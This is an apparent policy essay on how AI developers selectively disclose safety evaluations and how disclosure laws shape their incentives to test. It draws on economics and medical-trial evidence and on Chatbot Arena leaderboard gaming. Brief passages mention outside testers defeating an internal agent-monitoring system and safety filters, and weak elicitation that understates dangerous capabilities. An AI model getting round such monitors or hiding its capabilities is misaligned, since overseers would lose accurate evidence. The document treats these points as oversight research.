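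The estimator can't distinguish a real publishing cost from a gullible overseer. In the earlier example, the overseer treats silence as a score of 0.31, but the silent developers actually average about 0.155. A skeptical overseer combined with a publishing cost of 0.155 would produce the same disclosures. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the score the overseer grants silent developers, which is 0.31 if the overseer is gullible and 0.155 if it is skeptical.

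Bertomeu and colleagues show that the models of Dye and Verrecchia are versions of one model, in which each company privately knows its own cost of disclosure. It becomes Verrecchia's model when every company has the same cost, and Dye's when the cost is zero for some and infinite for the rest, because having no result is like having one that is impossible to publish. Their estimates from earnings forecasts suggest that these costs are high on average and vary a lot. The estimates come out this way partly because many companies published bad news that they would have withheld if they all had the same fixed cost. When costs differ this much, an overseer may be unable to tell whether a developer has no result or has one that is very costly to publish.

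Either method also needs many comparable disclosures, and a handful of frontier developers using different tests can't supply them. An overseer will usually have to rely on less formal signs.

| Cause of silence | Sign | Remedy | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may not have tested | It publishes an older result only after outsiders find a problem | Require a dated list of tests | Avoiding written findings |
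| Publishing is costly | It shares the result in confidence but not in public | Limit the audience or remove sensitive details | A trusting audience |
| Written findings create liability | Lawyers edit the research, or final versions omit findings from the drafts | Require records and protect reports, but not the harm itself | Not having tested |
| The audience is too trusting | Silent developers get the same terms as others | Set terms for missing results and publicize what silence hid | Costly publication |
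| Audiences want opposite results | It publishes middling results but not extreme ones | Announce in advance what each result will trigger | Having no need to advertise a very good result |
| The other side will use the evidence to set terms | It proves a range but withholds the figure | Limit how the evidence can affect the terms | Costly publication |

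## Reading a report that may leave things out

When a report gives no result for a test, an overseer can ask why, but many omissions leave no visible gap. If a developer runs a test five times and reports only the best result, the report is truthful but looks the same as one from a developer that ran the test once. This is *selective disclosure*, which means publishing true information while leaving out what is unfavorable. The overseer has to discount the results it can see by an amount that depends on how many results the developer had to choose from.

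### The best of several results

Suppose a test is so noisy that one run of an ordinary model is equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 1. A typical run scores 0.5. If the developer runs the test $N$ times, the scores divide the scale into $N+1$ gaps that are equally long on average, and only one of those gaps lies above the best score. So

$$E[\text{best of }N]=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

If a run is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of two runs averages 0.67, the best of five 0.83 and the best of twenty 0.95. A published score of 0.83 is high for a single run, average for the best of five and slightly low for the best of twenty.

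The same problem affects a test with only two outcomes. The test in the first section passed 95% of safe models and 30% of risky ones, and a pass raised the overseer's belief that a model was safe from 80% to 93%. If the developer can rerun the test and publish one pass, that pass means much less:

| Runs the developer can choose from | Chance that a risky model passes at least once | Belief that the model is safe after one published pass |
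|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 93% |
| 2 | 51% | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

With twenty runs, the overseer knows no more than it did before reading the report. These figures assume that luck varies independently from run to run. If risky models pass only because the questions are flawed, they will pass every time, and rerunning the test won't make the result any more misleading.

An overseer seldom knows which row of the table applies, just as it has to guess whether a silent developer tested at all. If half of developers run the test once and half run it five times, a pass should raise the belief to 87%, which is too low for developers that ran it once and too high for those that ran it five times. A developer that ran the test only once would want to say so, but it can't easily prove that there were no other runs. It would have to register the test before running it, or let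 an outsider run it.

### Whether readers discount enough

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested whether people make this correction. They assigned each of 414 students in New York to be a sender or a receiver. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn and drew balls from it. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried an A and 10% carried a D, the worst letter. The yellow urn had the reverse proportions. The sender saw the urn's color and all the balls drawn, and could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates and receivers for accurate ones. Everyone knew how many balls the computer had drawn.

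An A from a single draw makes the red urn 82% likely. But the receiver should learn almost nothing from an A that the sender picked out of fifty draws, because fifty draws from the yellow urn would nearly always include an A too.

Receivers became more skeptical as the number of draws rose, but not skeptical enough. When senders could show one ball, going from one draw to ten lowered receivers' estimates by 19 points for equally good balls, but it should have lowered them by 29, given what senders did. When senders could show three balls, going from three draws to fifty lowered estimates by 28 points instead of 43.

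With ten or fifty draws, senders almost always showed the maximum of three balls, and they chose the best ones. A rule requiring them to show exactly three would therefore have changed very little. Receivers made mistakes of similar size about hidden balls and hand-picked ones, but senders hand-picked balls far more often than they hid them, so hand-picking did more damage overall.

Asking for more results can help if the developer doesn't have too many to choose from. When senders had ten draws to choose from, the correlation between receivers' estimates and the truth rose from 0.26 to 0.62 if senders could show three balls instead of one. With fifty draws, there was no reliable improvement.

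A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people. This made communication more informative than the theory predicted. An overseer shouldn't count on a company preparing a product launch to have the same scruples. The overseer also won't usually know the number of draws, which every receiver in the experiment knew.

### What a developer can select

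The developer's simplest choice is which tests to publish. Suppose it has ten unrelated tests, each as accurate as the one above, and reports three passes. If the overseer had named those three tests in advance, a risky model would pass all three only 3% of the time, and the overseer could be 99% confident that the model was safe. But a risky model passes at least three of the ten tests 62% of the time, so if the developer picked which three to report, the overseer should be only 87% confident.

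A developer can also test many versions of a model and report only the best result. The best-documented case in AI involves popularity ratings rather than safety. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data from two million of these comparisons and found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

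Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to measure how much luck affects scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points in either direction, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true rating on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

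Some of the gain from testing many versions may be real. If a company releases the version that did best, its customers probably get a slightly better model, although the rating still exaggerates how much better. But the site didn't guarantee that customers could use the version it rated. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, but that doesn't affect the experiment with identical copies.

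On tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score makes the developer look better. The lowest of five runs on the noisy test averages 0.17. A developer can also get a low score if its *elicitation*, the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, is weak. A capable model may fail with poor prompts and no tools, and the developer can truthfully report the failure.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes an invented example in which one model averages 47% with standard methods, 53% with extra supporting software, and 64% when testers also allow it more computing and take the best of five attempts. Another example in the standard treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If that threshold were applied to the first example, the developer could decide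 the verdict by choosing the method. For these tests, the best of several attempts is the cautious figure to publish, because an attacker can also try several times.

If a model refuses dangerous questions and the test counts each refusal as a failure, a low score may reflect the safeguards more than the model's knowledge. In that case, an attacker who gets around the safeguards would have a more capable model than the report describes.

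### Deciding when to stop

A developer that publishes every result can still choose when to stop testing. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each run, there is a 50% chance that passes will outnumber failures after five runs. If the developer instead stops as soon as passes outnumber failures, or after five runs if that never happens, the chance that it can report mostly passes rises to 69%.

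An overseer who sees the full list of runs can allow for this, because one pass in one run is obviously thin evidence. The phrase "most runs passed" hides how thin it is. But even the full list omits runs the developer chose not to make. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that when a regulator can see every result and already favors keeping a product on sale, a company may stop testing early, because another test might turn the regulator against a product the company would still want to sell.

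If the overseer can work out how much testing a developer must have done, selective reporting may do no harm. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studied a biased sender whose research effort nobody else can observe. Suppose, for example, that half of all tests come out well on average, and that the first test costs the developer 1, the second costs 2, and so on. The overseer expects ten tests and sets leniency equal to the number of good results divided by ten. Full leniency is worth 200 to the developer, so each good result is worth 20 and one more test brings in 10 on average. The tenth test costs 10, so it is just worth running, but the eleventh costs more than it brings in. The developer therefore runs ten tests, as the overseer expected, and the overseer can count any missing result as a bad one.

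The overseer ends up fully informed, but the developer has spent 55 on tests just to avoid looking worse than it is. If the overseer could see the number of tests, running more wouldn't raise the average leniency the developer receives, so it would run fewer. Henry concludes that hidden effort always hurts the sender, here the developer, but can benefit society through the extra research, so a rule that makes developers publish everything could leave society worse off. This is difficult to apply to frontier models because the overseer would have to know the developer's costs and rewards well enough to guess the number of tests.

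### Antidepressants and the regulator's files

Medicine offers a rare chance to compare published results with the complete set. American drug companies seeking approval must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the agency's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those but only 14 of the other 36.

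*Publication Bias under Aggregation Frictions* (2018), which cites a newspaper report of these findings, adds that 11 of those 14 conveyed a positive outcome. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would therefore have found 48 apparent successes, or 94%, when only 38 of all 74 trials, or 51%, were positive. (Some accounts, including that paper's, mistakenly give 94% as the share of positive trials that companies published.) Even careful reading could not have revealed the difference, because it came mostly from trials that were never written up as articles.

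Trial registers address this by listing each trial, and the main outcome it will measure, before anyone knows the result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, for which registration became standard around 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary treatment had also improved, leaving less room for new drugs to do better.

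A register's usefulness also depends on how well it is enforced. Herresthal notes that companies often fail to carry out the studies that regulators request after approving a drug, or don't release all the findings. But when a registered trial has no published result, a regulator can at least see the gap and pursue it.

### Fuller forms and weak tests

Many model reports leave out standard sections. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing downloadable models. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings.

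A larger survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two of the models had a model card, but only 75% had safety-specific fields. Many safety sections included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone had tested it. Popular models had no better documentation than the rest, which suggests that users weren't demanding it.

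Both surveys mainly cover downloadable models. A completeness score also depends heavily on who writes the checklist. Mamirov and colleagues also had AI models score documentation against the team's own list of topics, and xAI scored about 80%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published the same month, gave xAI 14 out of 100.

STREAM asks for more specific information. McCaslin and colleagues refined its 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several cover the choices described above. The report should identify the exact version tested, describe the safeguards and elicitation methods, and give results under other conditions or explain why there are none. It should also state what score would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose that score before the test. If a detail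 is too dangerous to print, the developer can show it to an independent body, which vouches for it in the report.

However, the standard's criteria apply only to the tests that a report includes, and they don't require the developer to disclose which other tests it ran. For full marks, the developer must give the number of runs behind its published statistics, which may be fewer than the number it made. A developer could therefore run ten tests, report only three, and still get a perfect score.

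*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published results automatically instead of asking developers to fill in another form. It has collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and it flags what is missing. In 96.5% of cases, the source omitted at least one basic setting that a reader would need to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organizations had reported on the same measure in 181 cases, and in about half of these their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for how noisy each test is, but they still show that a single reported score is limited evidence of how a model performs.

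One objection to every checklist is that a developer can describe a poor test in perfect detail, which makes the test look better than it is. An exact average with narrow margins of error isn't reassuring if the questions have little to do with building a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed," and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They argue that a full description lets outside experts spot the flaws. That works if experts read the report, but an official who sees only a score of 27 out of 28 may be more reassured than before. Perhaps for this reason, Reuel and colleagues don't grade developers or rank them by completeness.

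### Questions for any model report

Where a report doesn't say how many results the developer had to choose from, the cost of producing another one is a useful guide. Rerunning a quick automated test costs almost nothing, so an overseer should assume that the developer may have done it many times. A months-long trial with human volunteers is hard to repeat, so the published one is more likely to be the only one. It is better to ask, and an overseer can put these questions to any developer:

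1. Which tests did you run on this model, including those that aren't in the report, and who chose them?
2. How many times did you run each one, and do the published figures include every run?
3. Is the version you tested the one that people will use, and how many other versions did you test?
4. Did the testers switch off the safeguards, and what was the score with the strongest elicitation method you tried?
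5. When did you decide on the passing score and the number of runs, and have you changed either since?
6. What result would have delayed the release?
7. Who outside the company has seen the complete records, and may they contradict you in public?

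## Deciding what to require: testing, reporting or both

A legislature could turn those seven questions into legal duties. The most obvious duty, to publish every test result, would require nothing of a developer that runs no tests. A developer may therefore decide not to test if publication is likely to hurt it, and then nobody would know whether the model is dangerous.

### How a reporting duty can discourage testing

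Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being safe. The developer doesn't know whether it is, but can find out for certain with a test that costs 5. If the overseer believes the model is safe with probability $m$, that belief is worth $100m$ to the developer.

Under a law that makes developers publish every result, suppose the overseer can also recognize developers that haven't tested. It believes that an untested model is 70% likely to be safe, which is worth 70. A developer that tests ends up with 100 or with nothing, and expects

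$$0.7\times 100+0.3\times 0-5=65.$$

Testing can move the overseer's beliefs up or down but doesn't raise them on average, so a developer would pay 5 for no expected gain. No developer tests, so the overseer learns nothing.

Now suppose developers may hide results, and a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. If they all test and publish only good results, the overseer takes silence as a bad result, so any silent developer gets 0, including one that skipped the test. A developer that tests still expects 65. Every developer therefore tests, and the overseer can identify every risky model by its missing result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory.

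More expensive tests make the outcome less certain. If no developer tested, silence would be worth 70, and a developer that tested would have a 0.7 chance of gaining another 30, an average gain of 21. A test that costs less than 21 is therefore worth running whatever other developers do. If the test costs between 21 and 70, either all developers test or none do, depending on how the overseer interprets silence.

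Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing is free. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assumed that each company has its own cost of testing, which outsiders can't see. As in Dye's model, companies with bad results can then stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them from companies that never tested. They found that companies have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary, but that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society.

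Suppose a model is 70% likely to be safe before testing, and a test costs 5 for half of developers and 90 for the other half. If developers may hide results, only the first half test. Of all developers, 35% publish a good result, 15% hide a bad one and 50% don't test. The silent developers make up 65% of all developers, and the untested ones with safe models make up 35% (70% of the untested half). The overseer should therefore believe a silent developer's model is 0.35/0.65, or 54%, likely to be safe. That is too high for developers hiding a bad result and too low for those that never tested, whose models are still 70% likely to be safe.

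If developers must publish, none test unless testing benefits them in some other way. If it also saves them 6, perhaps by catching faults before customers do, the first half of developers test even though they must publish. The table shows the average squared gap between the overseer's belief and the truth, counting a safe model as 1 and a risky one as 0.

| | Developers must publish | Developers may hide results |
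|---|---|---|
| Testing has no other benefit | 0.210 | 0.162 |
| Testing also saves the developer 6 | 0.105 | 0.162 |

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing also helps a company set a better price, because it reveals the product's risk. This gives the company some reason to test under either rule, but usually too little. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a company that must publish its results gains exactly half as much from testing as society does.

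This case for letting companies withhold test results depends on the additional tests identifying more safe products, so that consumers buy things they would otherwise have avoided. But the bad results stay hidden, which makes the case weaker for frontier AI, where an overseer's main concern is finding the dangerous models. Still, a developer that privately finds a danger can at least fix it.

Developers can also test too much. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. He distinguished information that can raise something's value from foreknowledge, which only tells one party its value sooner. In the example, every developer spends 5 and ends up with 65 instead of 70, which is a waste unless someone acts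 on the results. Safety tests are usually worth more than foreknowledge, because a developer can repair a fault and an overseer can delay a dangerous model.

### What the result depends on

The example assumed that overseers could recognize an untested model under the mandatory rule but not under the voluntary one. Polinsky and Shavell make the same two assumptions and admit that the two are in some tension. Their defense is that a state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, while a private auditor hired to certify a company's ignorance can't.

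If everyone could see which developers had tested, the voluntary rule would work no better than the mandatory one. A developer that had tested and stayed silent would get 0, while one that hadn't tested would keep 70, so nobody would test. A public list of tests helps an overseer interpret silence, but it therefore also gives developers a reason not to test.

The example also assumed that each additional point of trust is worth the same to the developer, but many real decisions have a cutoff. If a regulator blocks any model it considers less than 90% likely to be safe, an untested model is worth nothing and a test is worth 65, so developers will test even if they must publish the results. If the cutoff is 60%, an untested model is worth the full 100, and testing can only put the developer's approval at risk. A reporting duty therefore discourages testing most where overseers would approve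 an untested model.

What the developer knows before it tests is just as important. If it already knows that its model is safe and needs the test only to prove it, it will test and keep 95. An overseer who sees a developer refuse to test can then infer that its model is risky. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, studied a company that can investigate its supplier's social and environmental record. If the company doesn't know that record, the market learns most when investigations are hidden and disclosure is voluntary. For a company that does know, they turn to the opposite combination of visible investigation and mandatory disclosure. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure achieves the best possible outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when the seller knows more before investigating.

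Frontier developers are probably somewhere in between. Their staff have used a model for weeks before anyone runs the formal tests, and they run many tests for their own reasons. Customers pay for models that are good at finding software flaws, so a company will measure that skill whether or not it must publish the results. A reporting duty is more likely to discourage tests that can produce only bad news, such as attempts to defeat the company's own monitoring.

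Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure rules become equivalent if a company is liable for any harm to its customers, whether or not it was at fault, because customers then don't need to know the risk before buying. This is unlikely to hold for the worst AI accidents, whose victims may not be customers and whose damage may exceed what the company can pay. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, found that a company that isn't fully liable may learn too little about its product's risk, though companies may also learn too much.

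The same two economists returned to the subject in 2026 with *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of product risk information*, which Ding cites as a study of how the choice of rule affects testing. Its subtitle lists three influences: observability, product liability and the correlation between products' risks. Polinsky and Shavell had deliberately left out correlation by giving each company a different product. AI developers use similar methods, so one company's bad result may also lower trust in its rivals' models. Part of the harm from publishing it then falls on the rivals, and customers have fewer trusted alternatives. But a developer can also learn something from its rivals' tests without running its own.

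### Requiring the test as well

A law can avoid the problem by requiring developers both to test and to publish the results. Each developer in the example then expects 65, as it did when it could hide results, but the overseer no longer has to infer anything from silence. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because having to report results could no longer discourage testing.

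Governments can't regulate testing perfectly, because someone has to choose which tests to require. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but needn't test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. If regulators leave gaps like these for bicycles and mattresses, they will leave larger ones for AI models, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought of when choosing the tests.

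Leaving the choice to developers creates a different problem, because their tests may be too easy to pass. According to *Test Design*, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A public planner could raise the standard for a pass, which would make the market better informed and waste less on testing. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but to maximize revenue, and less testing takes place.

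Requiring certain tests can also lead developers to run only those. Any further test is optional, and a duty to publish its result discourages it for the same reason as before. The overseer can encourage further testing by giving slightly worse terms to developers that ran only the required tests. In the example, a developer would test voluntarily, even with a duty to publish, if an untested model brought it less than 65 instead of 70. The overseer would have to commit to those terms in advance, because 70 is the accurate value once it faces an untested model.

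### What to put in the report

Developers can escape some reporting duties more easily than others by staying ignorant. A developer necessarily knows which model it released, what safeguards it installed and how it rewrote its own rules, so a law can simply require it to report these facts. But it can avoid learning whether its model would help build a weapon, so here a law also has to require the developer to find out before reporting.

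The most basic item is a log of all the tests the developer ran, including abandoned ones. For each test, the log should give the date, the model version, the number of runs and who chose the test. An overseer can then judge how selective the published results are. Because a public log also shows who didn't test, it should come with a minimum set of compulsory tests. Ding recommends comparing companies' voluntary public warnings with compulsory logs that an oversight body or outside evaluator holds in confidence. If the logs were confidential, customers couldn't reward a developer for visibly not testing, although the regulator still could. Ding also points out that such a law would be difficult to evaluate if it changed which tests companies run, because results from before and after it wouldn't be directly comparable.

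For each required test, the developer should report the score next to the threshold it set beforehand. A result of "passed" omits how close the score was to the threshold, which an overseer needs to know if the developer later moves the threshold.

Requiring one convenient number may be worse than requiring none. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) studies a sender who can disclose the truth to a receiver who also sees a noisy public signal of it. In the laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less when the signal was favorable, and receivers who saw no disclosure guessed closer to the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, because it was good enough to influence receivers but too noisy to replace the disclosure. A single required benchmark could have the same effect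 if a respectable score made customers stop asking about what the benchmark doesn't measure.

The section on safeguards should describe which safeguards are in place, who has tried to defeat them, and whether they were switched on during the capability tests. Outside attempts are worth requiring because they reveal weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at the evaluation organization METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the filters. A company with weak safeguards has good reason not to invite such an attack if it must publish the outcome, so the law should require companies to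 undergo the attacks as well as report the results.

Itemizing changes, as Zhu proposed, is the easiest duty to justify because the company has just made the changes itself and needs no new research to list them. The list could also cover changes to tests, thresholds and safeguards since the previous report. If a developer replaces a test because models have become too capable for it, running both versions once on the same model would show whether the new one is easier.

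### Internal deployments

A reporting duty would add the most for models that developers use only internally, because outsiders have little evidence about them. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that performs tasks that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems. They include models that are also sold to the public, because the public has the same interest in how much independence a company gives its models whether or not they are sold. They sort what developers should report into four categories and consider the likely objections to each.

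| Category | Examples of what to report | Objections | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing they use | It reveals strategy and could push rivals to speed up; repeated testing is a burden | Delay publication, give rough figures, and test after major updates or every 90 days |
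| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human direction; share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | It exposes working methods and invites criticism | Publish summaries and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and approval steps; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behavior | It helps attackers and exposes weak practices | Publish how the company trains models to behave, but only outline specific safeguards |
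| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behavior; how often rules are reviewed | It discourages self-criticism, and rivals can use one company's weakness to excuse their own | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex. These examples are good evidence that such facts can be safe to publish, but weaker evidence that companies would volunteer unflattering ones.

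The objection about self-criticism is that, as in the worked example, a company that must publish the flaws in its internal controls has a reason not to look for them. Confidential review reduces the embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may still find the practices inadequate. They reply that developers benefit from discovering problems before they become serious incidents. This is less true when the harm would fall mainly on others.

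For companies that can't report everything at once, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four items:

1. which worrying behaviors the company monitors, and what it would do about them
2. how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
3. which safeguards apply to internal models
4. what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

They chose these items because the benefit is large and the burden is small. Companies also can't easily avoid them through deliberate ignorance, since existing records answer most of them. But the list omits the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, which may be the most informative item in the table. The fourth item is also weak, because a company can report 100% even if an expert only glances at each change. Charnock and colleagues suggest a later version could count the defects reviewers find.

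All of these reports are hard for outsiders to check. In May 2026, METR published one partial check, an assessment based on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was the first assessment to compare several companies' internal risks.

### Fixed lists and flexible standards

A fixed list of tests is easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether a developer ran each required test and reported the score. It also lets overseers compare companies. But it goes out of date, as Anthropic's biology tests did. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may already score close to the maximum on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the benchmarks they recommend, which measure skill at AI research and software engineering. Developers could also train their models for tests they knew were coming.

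A flexible standard, such as a duty to run "appropriate" tests, doesn't go out of date. But the developer decides what is appropriate, and a regulator that disagrees has to prove its case while knowing less about the model. The best compromise is probably for the law to list the subjects to test, such as biology, hacking and internal use, and for a technical body to choose and replace the tests. Developers would report on every subject and explain any test they left out. If the technical body is slow, the tests will still go out of date, as with the bicycle brakes.

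The timing of reports involves the same choice. Fixed dates are simple to enforce, while reports that follow a significant change are more informative but depend on the developer to notice the change and admit it. Charnock and colleagues propose combining them, with a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. One definition they describe counts a change as significant if it invalidates the company's last published argument that its models are safe. A large jump in ability would then call for a full report, while a quarter without significant changes would need little more than a confirmation of the last one. Developers would still report new uses on sensitive tasks, even if they thought the old argument covered them. But frequent changes could lead developers to rush their reports.

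### The cost to smaller developers

A test that costs 5 matters little to a developer for which full trust is worth 100, because it lowers the expected payoff only from 70 to 65. If full trust is worth 10, the expected payoff falls from 7 to 2, and if it is worth less than about 7, releasing the model loses money. Reporting has similar fixed costs. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come from setting up the process, with later reports costing less for companies that already produce model reports. They didn't estimate the amounts, and a small company may not have existing reports to build on.

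Exempting small developers would solve that problem but might also make them less open. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2019) found that companies outside a disclosure rule voluntarily published less when regulated companies were disclosing, and that the drop was larger where the regulated companies' reports revealed more about the unregulated ones. Something similar could happen in AI if customers assumed that a small developer's model was about as safe as the large developers' models they had read about. A company's size is also a poor measure of its model's danger. It makes more sense to base the required tests on what the model can do, and to reduce their cost by providing shared tests or a public laboratory.

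Disclosure can also affect companies that had nothing to hide. In 2019 the FDA ended a reporting exemption for some types of medical device and released 6 million reports of adverse events that it had withheld. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because companies reacted to what they learned about competitors' products, and less because they could no longer withhold information about their own. Some of the devices may have been worth abandoning, if they resembled products with bad records. But if investors in a small AI company responded the same way to a larger rival's incident reports, exempting the small company from reporting wouldn't protect it.

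## Choosing who receives the information

If a large company's incident reports went only to a regulator, they couldn't scare investors away from its smaller competitors, but customers and investors wouldn't learn anything from them. Lawmakers who require a report therefore also have to decide who can read it.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital computer systems. If it publishes the finding, software companies can repair the flaws, hospitals can reconsider their defenses, and investors can revise what they think the developer is worth. But criminals also learn what to attempt, and competitors learn that the developer may be ahead of them.

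### When a warning reaches a competitor

Ding models what happens when a competitor reads a safety warning. One developer privately knows whether a test has produced verifiable evidence of a danger and whether its own research is advanced. If it has found a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't directly reveal how advanced the research is. Outside defenders then reduce the risk, for example by repairing software. A rival sees whether there was a warning and either keeps its planned schedule or accelerates its next round of research.

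In Ding's worked example, a fifth of projects contain a danger. Advanced projects are more likely to contain one, so 70% of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Accelerating is worth 10 to the rival if the other developer is advanced, because there is then a market to catch up in, and nothing otherwise. It costs the rival 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, since haste then makes an accident that hurts both companies more likely. If the rival believes that a developer that issued a warning is advanced with probability $m$, it gains

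$$10m-3-3=10m-6$$

by accelerating. It therefore breaks even when $m$ is 0.6.

The developer's private return from warning, $b$, is its own benefit from the repairs plus any outside reward. Warning also has a reporting cost, which covers work such as independent validation and removing details that would help attackers. This cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12 across developers. If the rival accelerates, an advanced developer loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other developer loses 1.

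Let $x$ be the chance that the rival accelerates after a warning. An advanced developer warns if its reporting cost is below $b-3x$, and any other developer warns if its cost is below $b-x$. Advanced developers therefore withhold more of their findings than other developers do whenever $x>0$.

Suppose $b$ is 4. If the rival never accelerated, a third of both groups would warn, $m$ would be 0.7, and the rival would want to accelerate after all. If it always accelerated, only 8% of advanced developers would warn, compared with 25% of the others. $m$ would then fall to 0.44, and the rival would regret its haste. In equilibrium it accelerates just often enough to keep $m$ at 0.6:

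$$\frac{0.7(b-3x)}{0.7(b-3x)+0.3(b-x)}=0.6\quad\text{so}\quad x=\frac{b}{6.6}.$$

When $b$ is 4, the rival accelerates after 60.61% of warnings. Among developers with a dangerous finding, 18.18% of those with advanced research report it, compared with 28.28% of those with ordinary research. Given the same evidence of danger, a developer with a reporting cost of 3 would warn if its research were ordinary but stay silent if it were advanced.

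### Rewarding developers for warnings

A government might try to overcome this silence by rewarding developers' reports with money or some protection from lawsuits. According to the formula, raising $b$ from 2 to 4 doubles the share of each group that warns. It also doubles the chance that the rival accelerates after a warning, from 30% to 61%, so warnings followed by acceleration become four times as common.

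The rival's belief doesn't change. The reward leads developers that had been silent, including advanced ones, to issue warnings, which would raise $m$ above 0.6 if the rival behaved as before. But the rival then accelerates more often, which keeps enough advanced developers silent to bring $m$ back down. A regulator who checked that the warnings were still accurate and still came from the same mix of developers would see no sign of a faster race.

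In the example, defenders who receive a public warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration by the rival adds 4. Warnings therefore reduce the overall accident probability only if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. With no outside reward, $b$ is 0.75 and warnings lower that probability by 0.0202 points. The reduction is largest, at 0.0394 points, when the reward is 1.725. It falls to 0.0244 points at a reward of 3.25, where $b$ is 4, and when the reward exceeds 4.2, public warnings raise the probability.

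Ding also proves that unrewarded voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. A developer that pays to report and risks its lead must expect the repairs to reduce its losses by more than the rival's haste will increase them. The proof assumes that the developer would share in the harm from an accident. If the repairs protect its own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people, a warning can benefit the developer but harm everyone else.

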